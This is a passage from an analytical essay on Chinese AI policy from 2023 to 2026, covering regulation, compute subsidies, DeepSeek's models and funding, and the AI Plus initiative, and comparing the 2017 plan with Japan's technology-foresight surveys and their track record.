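Regulators also changed direction that spring. The internet regulator had published strict draft rules on 11 April, about two weeks before the Politburo's statement (DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), came out in July. It requires companies only to take effective measures to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data", exempts research that doesn't lead to a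 public service, and promotes shared computing power and public collections of training data. It also uses the terms "foundational models" and "pre-training", so the vocabulary of large models had reached national regulation by then.

Singer and Sheehan point out that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, was the second signatory to the rules, ahead of the science ministry, which had run the 2017 plan. The science ministry was losing its leading role in AI policy as large models became the main subject.

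### Computing power, data and vouchers

Beijing's officials described the need for computing power as "urgent". Heide reports that they planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, probably with priority for local teams building large models. They also set up a data partnership with nine founding members and considered opening some of the city's records for training. Such help would have been useful to the Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B, which was looking for chips in December 2021.

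Shenzhen's plan of 31 May 2023 included a group of AI funds with a target size of 100 billion yuan, according to Huanqiu's *人工智能产业布局提速* (2023). That is about 40 times what the major project offered in its four calls from 2018 to 2022. But the funds were for the whole AI industry, and a fund's target size is a poor guide to how much it will spend on training models.

Shanghai offered cheaper loans for AI projects, cutting interest rates by up to 1.5 percentage points until the end of 2027 (Jin, 2023, *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*). In October 2023, five city agencies added a policy devoted to large models, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）*. Local companies could get back up to 10 per cent of what they paid to rent computing power for developing large models. The city also promised to form an alliance for sharing training text, give awards for major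 results, and encourage state-owned organisations to buy models that had passed its tests. In November and December 2024, the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (2024) took applications for vouchers towards the cost of training models.

By the earlier estimate, renting the chips for a training run of GPT-3's size cost 10 million to 20 million yuan in 2022, so Shanghai's subsidy would have saved a company at most 1 million to 2 million yuan. This would hardly have persuaded anyone who didn't already want to train a model. Pooled computing power was more useful, especially to universities and start-ups that couldn't afford enough chips.

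However, much of the new capacity was poorly suited to training large models. Li Guojie, the academician who called large models a historic breakthrough, wrote in the same January 2025 essay that China was both short of computing power and wasting it. According to Li, computing centres that mainly served companies used only 10 to 15 per cent of their capacity. During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so engineers usually put them within a kilometre or two of one another. Several small centres in distant provinces can't easily share one large training run, though each can run finished models for users. Local governments had accepted that compute mattered but had spread it over many places, much as the ministry had spread its grants over many tasks.

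The 2017 plan praised the Chinese system's ability to concentrate forces on major undertakings. At a Beijing panel in March 2024, someone asked whether the state could pool the country's computing resources for a big push in AI. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, replied that this might have been possible under the planned economy decades earlier but would now be very difficult (Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*).

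### DeepSeek's models

Chinese companies meanwhile released many models. Singer and Sheehan report that developers registered 64 generative AI services with the internet regulator in 2023 and 238 in 2024. But private investment was scarce. In 2023 investors put $22.5 billion into generative AI in the United States and $650 million in China, according to Li's early February 2025 essay *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*.

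DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, did more than any other company to change the world's view of Chinese AI. It released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason at length, in January 2025. By Li's account, DeepSeek gained over 100 million users in seven days, and the share price of the chip designer Nvidia fell by 17 per cent in one day because investors feared that AI might need fewer chips than expected.

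V3 has 671 billion parameters. Like Wu Dao 2.0, it is a mixture of experts, with 256 specialised experts and one shared expert in most layers, and it uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. Li also describes how DeepSeek changed attention to save memory. While generating text, a model normally stores long lists of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. DeepSeek compressed these lists, reducing their memory use to between 5 and 13 per cent of what other large models needed.

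V3 used little compute for its ability, but it was still a product of scaling. Unlike Huawei's PanGu-α, it was trained on plenty of tokens. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3 had. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or ten times GPT-3's compute, assuming six operations per token for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters.

R1 is V3 with further reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and software checks them. Suppose two of eight answers to a sum are right, and each right answer earns one point. The group's average is 0.25, so right answers score 0.75 above it and wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Many earlier systems needed a second large network to estimate the average score, and DeepSeek saved that computation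 by using the group's average.

Li writes that this method drew reasoning ability directly out of the base model, without the usual training on worked examples. That is true of R1-Zero, an experimental version, but DeepSeek did use worked examples to train the R1 it released. In both models, the reasoning came from reinforcement learning on top of a strong general model, not from hand-written rules of logic.

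Li also argues that OpenAI goes from general models to specialised ones, while DeepSeek does the reverse, because a mixture of experts combines "small intelligences" into a large one. This makes V3 sound rather like crowd intelligence, which is misleading because DeepSeek trained all the experts together to predict tokens, and they specialised during training. It didn't join separately built models, such as a medical one and a legal one.

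### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using AI. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research before the American export controls of October 2022. There is no sign that the major project paid for the chips or for DeepSeek.

By DeepSeek's figures, renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million, or 40 million yuan. The major project's 2018 guide had offered an average of 54 million yuan per task. But DeepSeek's figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and research on earlier models, so a single grant of that size could not have created the company. Liang could pay for years of such work because a rich fund backed him and he didn't have to promise anyone a finished product. Bao Yungang had named such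 patient funding as one of OpenAI's advantages.

The plan may have helped DeepSeek indirectly. Li writes that nearly all of its staff were new graduates or doctoral interns from China's best universities, and that Liang rejected applicants with more than eight years' experience. The state funds most of those universities, and the 2017 plan had called for more degrees in AI. DeepSeek's success weakens the argument that China lacked the talent for large models, since people who had studied in China built one of the best in the world within two years of the company's founding. It is hard to say how much the plan contributed to this supply of talent, because students had good reasons to choose AI without it.

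The plan's research agenda had little to do with DeepSeek's success. The plan listed deep reinforcement learning among many other methods, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design descends from one that Google published in January 2017. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders were "seemingly surprised by their developers' success", which suggests that they hadn't been counting on DeepSeek.

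The state had played little part in DeepSeek's rise, but once the company was famous, officials began to treat it as a national asset. State-owned companies and local governments hurried to adopt its models. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's managers, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

### AI Plus and the new Five-Year Plan

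In April 2025, three months after R1, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018 (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*). Xi Jinping said that China's overall AI strength had risen sharply but that it still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. According to the official Chinese summary, he called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, a strong focus on applications, and a company-led innovation system. The invited lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who was first author on a 2017 paper about hybrid-augmented intelligence, one of AI 2.0's five directions.

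AI Plus became an official slogan in the government's annual report of March 2024. The State Council turned it into a detailed policy in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), released on 26 August. The policy aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have adopted new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

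Large models appear by name in the section on science, which calls for "large-scale scientific models". Under the main item on models, officials are to "support multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation" and speed up research on more efficient training and inference. Other items call for high-quality data sets, synthetic data, open-source projects and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

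A developer of large models could use nearly everything on that list. The item on models doesn't mention knowledge graphs or crowd intelligence. Some older ideas survive elsewhere in the policy, which calls for industries to produce more "reusable expert knowledge" and for people to work in coordination with computers. It sets numerical targets with deadlines for how widely people should use AI, but none for the models themselves. The 2017 plan likewise set such targets for the AI industry's revenue but not for its models. A later manufacturing policy, in CSET's translation, is more specific and calls for the deep application of "three to five general purpose large models" in factories.

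China's parliament passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The passages quoted in The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* are more about chips, computing and applications than models. The plan says China must "develop high-performance artificial intelligence chips" and calls for national computing hubs, possible ultra-large clusters and cheaper computing for small firms. Huanqiu also quotes its line that China should "strive to gain the edge in AI applications".

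Readers disagreed about the tone. The columnist Chen Changhua called it "remarkably subdued" on AI, given how well Chinese developers were doing. According to a summary of his article *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* on the site of the business magazine Caixin (Chen, 2026), he attributed the caution to fear that AI would take graduates' jobs. The summary adds that state money favours industrial automation over the most advanced research, which pushes AI companies towards cheap products that earn revenue.

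Other readers noticed the plan's confidence. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. It also quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalled that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

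The two impressions are compatible if the government is confident about chips and applications and content to leave the models to companies. That division of labour was sensible in 2026, because companies were already training good models but couldn't build a chip industry by themselves. It had worked badly in 2021, when few companies had a reason to pay for large training runs.

The government still preferred to measure success by industry revenue. In March 2026 the head of the planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, said that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same target the 2017 plan had set for them. Jin puts the value of China's core AI industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022, already above the plan's target of 400 billion for 2025. Yet ChatGPT showed in 2022 how far behind China was in large models, a problem that progress towards the revenue target had not revealed.

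### Scientists who doubted large models

By 2025 the Chinese state accepted large models as the main route to capable AI, but not as the only one. The fullest account of this is *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The study begins with public statements by leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, took the strongest position, saying that enlarging existing models can't produce general AI. He compared China's achievements in large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the Moon. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted to imitate the structure of the brain.

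Others wanted to keep large models and add to them. Tang Jie of Tsinghua, who led Wu Dao and GLM-130B, thought scaling could still go much further but that research on the brain might inspire better methods. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing academy that built Wu Dao, named three routes: large models trained on big data, robots that learn by reinforcement, and emulation of the brain. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, proposed combining large models with knowledge graphs and the laws of physics, which is close to what Pan and his colleagues were recommending by then.

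Hannas and colleagues then looked for the same doubts in research papers. They searched CSET's database for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found 35 papers this way and 43 more through web searches. They discarded 15 as off topic, and a neuroscientist on the team read the other 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses, including poor reasoning, invented facts and a lack of contact with the physical world.

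This method can show that doubters exist and hold senior posts, but not how common they are. The team searched for papers on the limits of large models and didn't compare their number with the much larger number of papers on building such models. Some of the 24 papers are hardly critiques. One surveys how models learn from examples in a prompt, and another describes ways to adapt a pretrained model with less computation. Several of the scientists also run institutes that depend on funding for other approaches.

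The study's main conclusion is that these other approaches "have Chinese state backing". Its evidence is mostly policy documents, such as the item on new routes in Beijing's 21 measures and a 2024 plan for embodied AI from the city's Haidian district, where more than 90 companies were building large models. The study gives no budget showing how the money was divided. Beijing's list had four measures on large models and one on alternatives, which suggests the alternatives were secondary.

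Some of the technical criticism has also held up poorly. Hannas and colleagues wrote that large language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that there was no theoretical basis for hoping it would emerge from training. R1 came out the same month, and by late 2026 large models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The criticisms of energy use and opacity have held up better.

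Chinese opinion was more divided than the study suggests. At the March 2024 panel, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing academy, said that people who expected large models to hit a limit soon were "actually not real practitioners". Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also saw no limit yet, but thought that small specialised models would remain cheaper for some jobs. Zhang disagreed with him about this, and warned that China might not repeat its past success with applications, because each new general model could put specialised products out of business.

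### Li Guojie on the limits of scaling

Li took a middle position in the January 2025 essay. He thought scaling might have reached its ceiling, but compared it with Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. People had announced the end of Moore's law for years, but companies kept finding ways to extend it. He expected models to keep growing for perhaps several more years, though no technology can advance in one direction for ever.

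In his February essay, written after R1, Li argues that the scaling law is a generalisation from a few years' experience, not a scientific law like Newton's, and that for investors it is a bet on one technical route. He estimates that between GPT-3 and GPT-4 parameters grew about tenfold, chips 24-fold and total compute 70-fold. He thinks such growth can't last, just as airliner speeds and processor frequencies stopped rising.

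The arithmetic supports part of this argument. With the exponent of 0.050 that OpenAI measured in 2020, using 70 times the compute multiplies the error by 70^−0.050, or about 0.81, a fall of 19 per cent. Another 19 per cent fall would take another 70-fold increase. But when to stop adding compute depends on what a lower error is worth, which the formula doesn't measure. A small fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability, as Chinchilla's exam results showed.

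Li wrote that there were no grounds for saying scaling had already ended, and noted that artificial networks were still at least a hundred times simpler than the brain's network of connections. He also denied that DeepSeek had made computing power unimportant, because he expected running models for users to take more of it than training them.

### A hedge or the older vision

The state's continuing support for several routes may be a hedge. China organised its research around five directions in 2017, and the main advance came from elsewhere. An official who remembered this would have good reason not to rely entirely on large models. The hedge also costs the state little, because companies now pay for most large training runs and a modest grant can sustain a brain-inspired project. The Beijing measures and the AI Plus policy are both consistent with this interpretation, since they give large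 models most of what they need and leave room for other architectures.

But the same policy could come from an attachment to the older vision. In his March 2024 speech, Wu Zhaohui, by then a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China should explore general AI by several routes. Hannas and colleagues report that he mentioned embodied AI, intelligence spread across groups, hybrids of people and machines, augmented intelligence, and autonomous decision-making systems. The last four correspond to three of AI 2.0's five directions. Someone choosing a hedge from scratch would probably not have produced a list so close to the 2016 one.

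Political control may be another motive. Hannas and colleagues suggest that the party dislikes large models because nobody can fully inspect or censor them, and that it therefore likes Zhu's proposal for machines with built-in values. This explanation was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. Singer and Sheehan think regulators have become confident that they can control what chatbots write. A chatbot's mistake also reaches one user at a time, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

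Each of the two main readings is right about some of the people involved. City governments and the planning agency had little stake in AI 2.0 and adopted large models quickly. The scientists and science officials who had worked on the older programme also accepted large models, but fitted them into a scheme that still had room for their own fields. Pan's belief that demand should drive AI survived best across both groups. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* translates a September 2025 essay by Huang Ping, a policy scholar in Shenzhen, who thinks China should stop spending so heavily on basic research. He wants the state to create demand for applications, because China is better at improving and selling a technology than at inventing it. That advice works as long as others keep making their inventions available, or a company like DeepSeek produces inventions without the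 state asking for them.

### The gap in late 2026

China's lag behind the leading American laboratories has shrunk greatly. After OpenAI published GPT-3, a Chinese group took 26 months to finish training a comparable model. R1 followed o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by about four months. Chen cites a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Chinese developers had built seven of the world's 28 strongest language models as of 10 March 2026.

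Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its parameters on 4 November. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, was among the believers in scaling whom Zhang Hongjiang recommended to his audience in 2024. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and kept its parameters private.

The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still some months behind the best publicly available American models. A more exact figure would be misleading because the gap varies by test. The leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the best systems in each country is probably wider than the public rankings show.

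## What the case shows about technology forecasting by states

Many governments try to predict technology in roughly the way China did, through a practice called technology foresight. They ask experts which technologies will matter, turn the answers into a list of priorities, fund those priorities and later review the results. Japan has a long published record because its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971. The Japanese results help show which of the 2017 plan's faults are common and which were specific to China.

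### Choosing the experts

A small group usually decides what a foresight exercise will ask about. According to slides from MEXT, Japan's education and science ministry, an 11-member committee and seven panels with 74 members chose the 702 topics for the country's eleventh foresight survey, published in 2019. They first looked at the 923 topics from the previous survey, 895 active research areas and several other sources. Panel members also recommended organisations whose members could answer the questionnaire.

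Experts may favour their own fields and recommend people who agree with them. In China, for example, Pan Yunhe included his own field, cross-media intelligence, among the five directions. But self-interest can't fully explain AI 2.0, since American planners with no stake in it also expected AI to work mostly alongside people.

### How the Delphi method reaches a consensus

Japan gathers its experts' judgements by the Delphi method, which was originally a way to estimate when a technology would arrive (Cuhls, 2016). *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy's request for participants, describes how the twelfth survey would work.

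1. Eight panels wrote about 836 short statements about technologies that might exist by 2055.
2. In June and July 2024, experts judged how important each technology was, how Japan compared with other countries, when the technology would arrive and what Japan should do about it.
3. The organisers worked out the median date for each statement, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order.
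4. In a second round, planned for August and September, the same people would answer the same questions again. In a Delphi survey they can first see how everyone else answered, so their views tend to converge.

Suppose seven experts had predicted in 2017 when a single program would be able to translate, write a school essay and write simple code, and their answers were 2022, 2035, 2038, 2040, 2042, 2045 and 2060. The median is 2040. After seeing it, the expert who said 2022 might choose a later date. Even if that expert doesn't, an official who reads only the median will not learn that one person expected the program within five years, or why.

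A second survey round tends to move predicted dates a little later. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* found that the second round changed the median for about a fifth of the topics, typically by two or three years, and narrowed the range of answers for about half. The institute based its main analysis of that survey on the first round to keep a broad range of answers.

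Cloning is the best-known miss. Experts in the 1997 survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015, but shortly after they answered, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) treats this as a typical weakness of a method that reports the median and may lose the foresight of a minority.

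Organisers could keep minority views by asking for reasons as well as dates. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, found that large surveys seldom do this. They suspect that governments want to show that many experts took part. Such surveys have about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 questions, so a full set of answers could run to 900,000, too many for anyone to read a reason for each.

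It is much less clear that consensus screened out a minority bet in China. The 2017 plan came from an academy's study and from drafting across the ministries, and judging by its text, the drafters seem to have reached agreement by adding items. Someone who believed in large networks could probably have had an item included, as the supporters of unsupervised learning did. The difficulty was getting enough money for any one item. Cloning is therefore the only clear case here of consensus hiding a correct minority view.

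### Lists that are hard to get wrong

In July 2025 the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had developed AI 2.0, published another list, this time of nearly 300 technologies it expects to become hotspots within five to ten years, according to China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025). With so many entries, some will almost certainly succeed, but the list would be little help to a ministry choosing which ten projects to fund.

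Vague wording, like length, makes a forecast easier to confirm. In Japan's 1992 survey, experts predicted that AI "mimicking the thought process in the brain" (the approximate wording) would arrive in 2017. In 2009, eight years before that date, assessors decided that this had partly happened. Neural networks had not yet made their breakthrough in image recognition, and ChatGPT was 13 years away. The assessors' decision is defensible, because even a simple neural network imitates the brain in some sense, but on that reading almost any progress in AI would have confirmed the forecast.

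China's plan was both long and vague about research, as its 2020 target of "important progress" shows.

### Japan's score

Japanese assessors classify topics from past forecasting surveys as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised by 2009. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering, gives the status of the topics roughly 20 years after each survey.

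| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the successes are partial, and the share of full successes fell with every survey. The institute points out that later surveys had more topics about whether a technology would come into wide use. Wide use depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to judge, so assessors often call such topics partly realised.

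The institute later assessed 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys. Its staff searched press releases and news reports for evidence, asked a network of experts about the doubtful cases, and had people with forecasting experience settle the final scores. The institute's annual report for 2022 again gives a success rate of about 70 per cent. A topic with an unclear definition counts as partly realised if it has come true "to some extent".

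These scores leave out two things a government would want to know. Assessors of the first five surveys didn't compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A success rate also covers only the topics on the list. A survey that lists 1,000 technologies, 700 of which arrive, scores 70 per cent even if it omits the most important invention of the period.

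AI itself nearly became such an omission. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all the surveys for topics containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence". They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010, two years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition. The number then rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The search would have missed a topic on, say, machine translation that didn't use either term. Still, the experts' interest followed the booms in AI rather than predicting them. China's plan fits this pattern, since it came out the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

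Japan's forecasters also tended to predict uses better than methods. All of the first five surveys included network services, such as booking travel or buying goods, but none mentioned the internet. In the 1992 survey, the forecasters expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard that the internet overtook. Assessors attributed around 30 per cent of the failed topics from 1987 and 1992 to the arrival of an alternative technology. AI 2.0 similarly did well on uses and badly on methods, so this fault was not unique to China.

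### A roadmap reviewed by one of its own experts

In 2009, the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a roadmap for information technology up to 2050. Li Guojie led the expert group. *人工智能驱动信息技术体系重构与再造* (Hong Xuehai, 2025) compares the roadmap and a 2013 follow-up with the events of the next 15 years.

| Forecast | Hong's evidence |
|---|---|
| A revolution in information science, with sweeping change from 2020 to 2035 | The rapid progress of AI |
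| People, machines and physical objects merge into one system | Mobile internet, connected factories, brain implants |
| Computing alternates between central and scattered machines about every 20 years | Cloud computing, and personal computers that run AI |
| Chips advance by three routes: smaller parts, new ways of combining them, and new materials | Wafer-sized chips, stacked modules, carbon nanotubes |
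| Software improves as steadily as chips have | AI writes over a quarter of Google's new code |

Hong concluded that the theory forecasts had met expectations and that the technology forecasts had largely done so. He lists no failed forecasts. He works at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology, belonged to the roadmap's expert group, and thanks Li for comments on the review. A reviewer in his position had little reason to look for failures, though this doesn't make his examples false.

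The roadmap deserves credit for its dates. Its drafters expected the main new technology to become clear after 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. They based this partly on a theory of long waves in the economy, and expected advances in supercomputing, network science and computational thinking as well as in AI. An official who trusted this forecast would have known roughly when to expect a big change, but had little help in deciding what to fund.

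Other predictions are too flexible to test. One is that computing cycles between centralized and distributed machines. Cloud computing and AI on personal computers are growing at the same time, so it is hard to see what evidence would have counted against such a cycle.

Hong's own remarks show how quickly a forecast can go wrong. In January 2025 he wrote that work on GPT-5 had run into trouble and that scaling on text might have reached a limit, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. His claim that models could also improve by using more compute while they answer was better supported.

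In two Chinese cases, Hong's review and Pan's committee, experts judged a programme they had helped to write. Reviewers checked results mainly against the original list in Hong's review, the Japanese assessments and China's 2020 evaluation.

### Forecast, signal or source of capacity

One could object that the 2017 plan was never mainly a forecast. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) presents even Japan's Delphi survey partly as a platform where officials, funders, researchers and companies can discuss the future. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* suggests that the Chinese plan's drafters might admit their targets for specific years were "educated guesses". On this view, the leadership used the plan to tell local governments, investors and students that it wanted AI.

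There is good evidence that the 2017 plan's message reached local governments. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, counts more than 6,000 local policies mentioning AI between 2017 and May 2023, over 500 of them with AI in the title. Several provinces promised more than 100 billion yuan each. Some of these policies would have appeared anyway, because local governments had AI programmes before 2017. But the provincial policies that the paper examines most closely cite the plan by name, so officials at least used it to justify their policies.

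Local officials also changed the plan's emphasis. Khanal and colleagues found that these officials put their own economies first and didn't share the central government's interest in national security. A province that wanted jobs and tax revenue soon would favour cameras, robots and industrial parks. The plan therefore brought a great deal of money into AI, but not much of it went to large models, as the GLM-130B team found when it looked for a sponsor.

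A third reading is that the plan built up people, chips and companies that China could later use for large models, which would explain how the country caught up so fast after 2022. The timing is possible but tight, because a student who entered a four-year degree created in response to the plan could have graduated in 2022 at the earliest, in time to join DeepSeek as a junior researcher. According to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), China had also passed the United States in the number of AI publications by 2015, so a large share of the talent was there before the plan.

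*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government venture funds backed AI firms in more places than private funds did. The government funds chose firms that looked weaker at first but then grew faster, and private investors often later backed the same firms. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre, reports that 71 per cent of the AI firms that received both kinds of money got the government's first, but that it is unclear whether the results justified the cost. The 2017 plan may have steered this money towards AI, but it didn't create the funds, whose rapid growth *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) dates from 2014 and connects with a reform of the budget law.

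Patent counts are weaker evidence than they appear. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* reports that China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197. But AI's share of all patents was about 20 to 21 per cent in both countries, so China's lead comes from granting more patents overall. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that China's AI patenting is spread across many cities and across private firms, universities and state companies, whereas a few large firms dominate in the United States. That breadth fits the capacity reading, though it doesn't show what caused it.

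### What studies of the plan's effects can measure

To measure the plan's effect, a researcher would need to compare China with a China that had no plan. Economists often get around this problem by comparing places that a policy reached with places that it didn't. Suppose companies in cities with an official AI pilot zone go from 100 patents to 150, while those in other cities go from 80 to 110. The first group gained 50 patents and the second gained 30, so the researcher attributes the difference of 20 to the zones.

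*Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* compares Chinese companies inside and outside AI pilot zones from 2011 to 2023 and finds that the zones reduced low-value patenting in green technology. This result may be sound for the zones. But the State Council issued the 2017 plan to every province at once, so the comparison subtracts any effect the plan had on the whole country.

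*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, avoids this difficulty by comparing countries. It uses AI patents and policies from 42 countries to follow individual inventors before and after their governments adopted a national AI policy. After adoption, inventors filed more patents that differed from what others were filing, but their total patents and average citations per patent fell relative to those of inventors in countries without such a policy. Their output began to recover after about three years.

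The study by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence that national AI plans change what researchers do, and it favours the idea that such plans encourage risk. It is much weaker evidence about China, because the result is an average across countries that holds even when China and the United States are left out. The study measures novelty by how much a patent's wording differs from that of other patents, so an unusual brain-inspired chip counts for as much as an unusual way to train a large model. It cannot show whether the five directions were a good choice.

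The signal reading therefore has the most direct support, and the capacity reading is plausible but unmeasured. Neither is an excuse for the plan's poor forecast of technical priorities, because the science ministry treated the five directions as a forecast when it used them to decide which research to fund.

### Remedies and their costs

Several changes might have helped China notice large models sooner. The evidence for each is thin, and most of it comes from single cases.

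| Remedy | Main cost | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small bets, then a large one | Most bets fail | 1: OpenAI's path to GPT-3 | None |
| Small, fast grants | Weak control over spending | 1: the cheap first GPT | None |
| Open compute | Idle or outdated chips | 1: GLM-130B | 1: China's underused computing centres |
| Early-warning indicators | False alarms | None | 1: Japan's eighth survey |
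| Scheduled revision | Disruption to long projects | 1: AI's return to Japan's surveys | 1: China's 2020 evaluation |

Japan's Fifth Generation project followed a single direction, while China's major project spread its money too thinly. A ministry could start with many small projects and move most of the money to whichever improves fastest, as China's ministry did for large models in 2022. It would have to accept many failures, since Liu and colleagues found that most of the novel AI projects funded by the American government did not lead to breakthroughs. Officials would also have to stop projects that were meeting their targets but had fallen behind a better method, which is harder to defend than stopping a failing project.

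**Small, fast grants** are the cheapest option. One per cent of the funding in the major project's four calls would have been about 24 million yuan, enough for 120 grants of 200,000 yuan. By the earlier estimate, each grant could have covered the chip rental for a model like the first GPT. The ministry would have had to give up its detailed targets and long applications, and some of the money would have gone to weak or dishonest applicants. The grants would also have covered only a first experiment, so a team with a good result would still have needed someone to pay for a run a thousand times larger.

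**Open compute** would have dealt with that next step. At the rental prices assumed earlier, 1,000 of the best chips of 2018 would have cost 90 million to 180 million yuan a year, or about 4 to 7 per cent of the funding in the four calls. If a supplier could have been found, that cluster could have trained nearly three models of GPT-3's size in a year. But chips lose value quickly, they may stand idle as in many of China's later computing centres, and someone must be willing to give one team all of them for months.

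Early-warning indicators have a poor record so far. Japan added a search of research databases for fast-growing fields, and scenarios written by outstanding individuals, to its eighth survey, published in 2005, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's account, but the next survey had no topic on AI. Paper counts may be the wrong indicator, since they rise only after many researchers have changed direction. From 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs, or the number of tasks one model could do, would have been a better sign. However, a ministry that funded every fast-rising trend would also fund some that soon levelled off.

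Scheduled revision forces officials to revisit their forecasts, and it brought AI back into Japan's surveys. But Kishimoto and Tomizawa point out that panels choose their topics several years before a survey appears. GPT-3 and ChatGPT came out between the 2019 and 2025 surveys, so a five-year cycle is too slow for AI. China's plan already called for annual assessments, which suggests that the choice of reviewers matters more than the timetable. Outsiders with no stake in the original list would be more likely to say it was wrong. They would also know less about the field, and laboratories would struggle to plan five-year projects if a new panel could change the priorities every year.
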